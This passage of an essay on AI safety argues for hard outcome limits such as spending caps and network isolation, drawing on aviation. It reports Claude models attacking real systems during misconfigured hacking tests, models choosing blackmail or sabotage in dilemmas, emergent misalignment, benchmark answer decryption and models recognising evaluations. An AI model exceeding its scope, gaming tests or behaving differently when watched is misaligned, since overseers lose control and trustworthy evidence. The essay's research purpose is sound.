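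It would probably have worked here. By the pull-out formula used for China Airlines 006, a 2.5 g pull at about 190 metres per second on a 5° descent would have levelled the aircraft off within about 30 feet of further descent. The aircraft could then have climbed more than 4,000 feet by slowing to 100 metres per second, even without extra thrust. A system that took over at the first ground warning would have had a good chance of clearing the slope.

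But an F-16 pilot can override the system. That makes sense for protecting a pilot who is unconscious or confused, but it defeats the purpose if the danger is what the pilot intends. To stop a wrong goal, an outcome limit must be one that the person or controller it restrains can't override. On an airliner, that brings back the risk of false data, since an error in the terrain map could keep a fit, well-meaning crew from landing. The choice is easier with a neural network, because engineers can give the override to a person and withhold it from the network.

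The wider argument is that a bounded system does less harm whatever its goal, so nobody has to find out what the goal is. If an AI agent that buys supplies can spend at most $200 a day, it can waste at most $73,000 a year, whether it is confused, badly trained or working against its owner. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because a hundred copies with separate caps could waste $7.3 million a year.

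Bounds may matter more when a system pursues the wrong goal than when it is incompetent. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent only causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

Recent incidents with language models support the case for outcome limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the open internet. In a separate evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on while Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a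 simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

The models in these incidents may have had a wrong goal, or they may only have mistaken a real network for a simulated one. Cutting the test environment off from the internet would have prevented the harm in either case, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

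The four earlier cases also show that a limit can be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents.

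### Harm that no instrument measures

Terrain clearance makes a good limit because engineers have a map, a unit of measurement and a model that predicts where the aircraft will be in ten seconds. Internet access is even simpler, since a connection is either open or closed. Many of the harms people fear from AI systems have none of these advantages. Bad advice may read like good advice, and a flaw that an agent leaves in a program may do no damage for months. In these cases, a filter has no quantity to compare with a threshold when the agent acts.

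Engineers can limit a stand-in for the harm, but a system can stay within that limit and still cause the harm. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about pairs of reward functions, such as a true goal and its stand-in. A pair is "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can increase one while decreasing the other. If the system may behave in any way, including randomly, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and therefore useless as a guide. Unhackable pairs in which neither is constant exist when designers restrict the range of possible behaviour, which is easier for narrow tasks.

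The theorem is about systems that maximise the stand-in, which is more than a limit requires. A spending cap can be useful without representing everything the owner cares about. Still, a capable system whose goal conflicts with the limit will tend to find the harms the stand-in misses, whereas a merely clumsy system would reach them only by chance.

The topic of a request is one stand-in already in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send requests on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity, to a weaker model. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests. They mainly defend against misuse by people. A model with a goal of its own could do harm while working on a permitted topic, much as the Germanwings autopilot stayed within the permitted speeds.

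The reply works where someone can name the harm, measure it and predict it early enough. This is often possible for money, network access and physical movement. For other harms, an outcome limit is only as good as the measurement that stands in for the harm, and learned systems differ from aircraft in three ways that make a good stand-in hard to find.

### Variables that nobody listed

Designers know in advance from aerodynamics that angle of attack matters, but a learned system's behaviour may depend on a variable that nobody thought to record. Even in CoinRun, the agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, and the researchers needed more experiments to tell which.

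In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour had mattered more than shape, although the training reward favoured neither.

The behavior of language models depends on variables that are harder to guess. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional dilemma in which it could sabotage research. It did so significantly more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think that under another name, the model reverts to acting like the AI characters in its earliest training texts, many of them from science fiction.

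Training a model on a narrow subject can also change its behaviour in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists harmful advice and "unpopular aesthetics" among the training data that have caused it. An engineer setting limits for a model would be unlikely to start with its aesthetic preferences.

Researchers can look for such variables inside the network, as activation capping does, but they still have to know which direction to look in. A test pilot knows to raise the angle of attack, but researchers can't run the same kind of test on a variable they haven't listed.

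### Tests that cover less than they seem to

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also give the clearest recent example of a test result that did not carry over. Models facing a fictional dilemma sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. To correct this, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option.

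| Training data | Average misbehaviour in three test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and careful ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |

Judged by the test alone, the last model seems to have almost stopped misbehaving. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

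Training on a different data set generalised better. Its conversations are quite unlike the test: a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the test as with 85 million tokens of data that closely resembled the test, and it did better in the audits. The researchers suspect that this works because the model learns the reasons for good behaviour. They also warn that their tests cannot rule out harmful actions in situations nobody has tried.

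Repeating a test cannot make up for a gap in its coverage. If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below 1%. But if the tests leave out a kind of task that makes up one in 20 real tasks, and the model misbehaves in a fifth of those, it will misbehave in 1% of all its work and still pass every test.

Developers don't have to test everything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find it anywhere. The training had to break the link between the coin and the end of the level, which it could do without covering the whole level. Knowing which link to break is easy when the goal is a coin, but it can be difficult with other goals.

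### Systems that recognise tests

A wing stalls at the same angle whether or not it is being tested, but people can behave differently when they are examined. The BEA notes that medical checks can fail when a pilot hides an illness. Language models can also often tell a test from ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using a collection of 746. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family. Some of this may reflect writing style, because which model had written the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. The study also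 doesn't measure whether models think about this distinction without being asked.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using only the model's internal activations.

It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which this had little or no effect on the answers of openly available models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave when a scenario tempted it to.

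Newer models may react more strongly to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

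Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

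Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model worked out which benchmark it was taking while answering questions that required difficult web searches, and then decrypted the answers. In the four hacking incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real systems. A model that misbehaves only when it believes nothing is at stake could still do real damage if it is wrong.

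All this weakens the evidence for a validated region, because that evidence assumes a system will behave in service as it did under test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It also describes a partial remedy. Researchers trained a model to act differently under test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers already knew what the hidden behaviour was.

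An outcome limit is less exposed to this problem. A spending cap or a closed network connection works the same way whether or not the model classifies the situation as a test, and engineers can check it without relying on the model to behave well. Airbus's test pilots check a limit in a similar way when they hold the stick fully back. For a language model, testers would have to test the limit against the most harmful actions they can devise, but a capable model might still produce one they missed.
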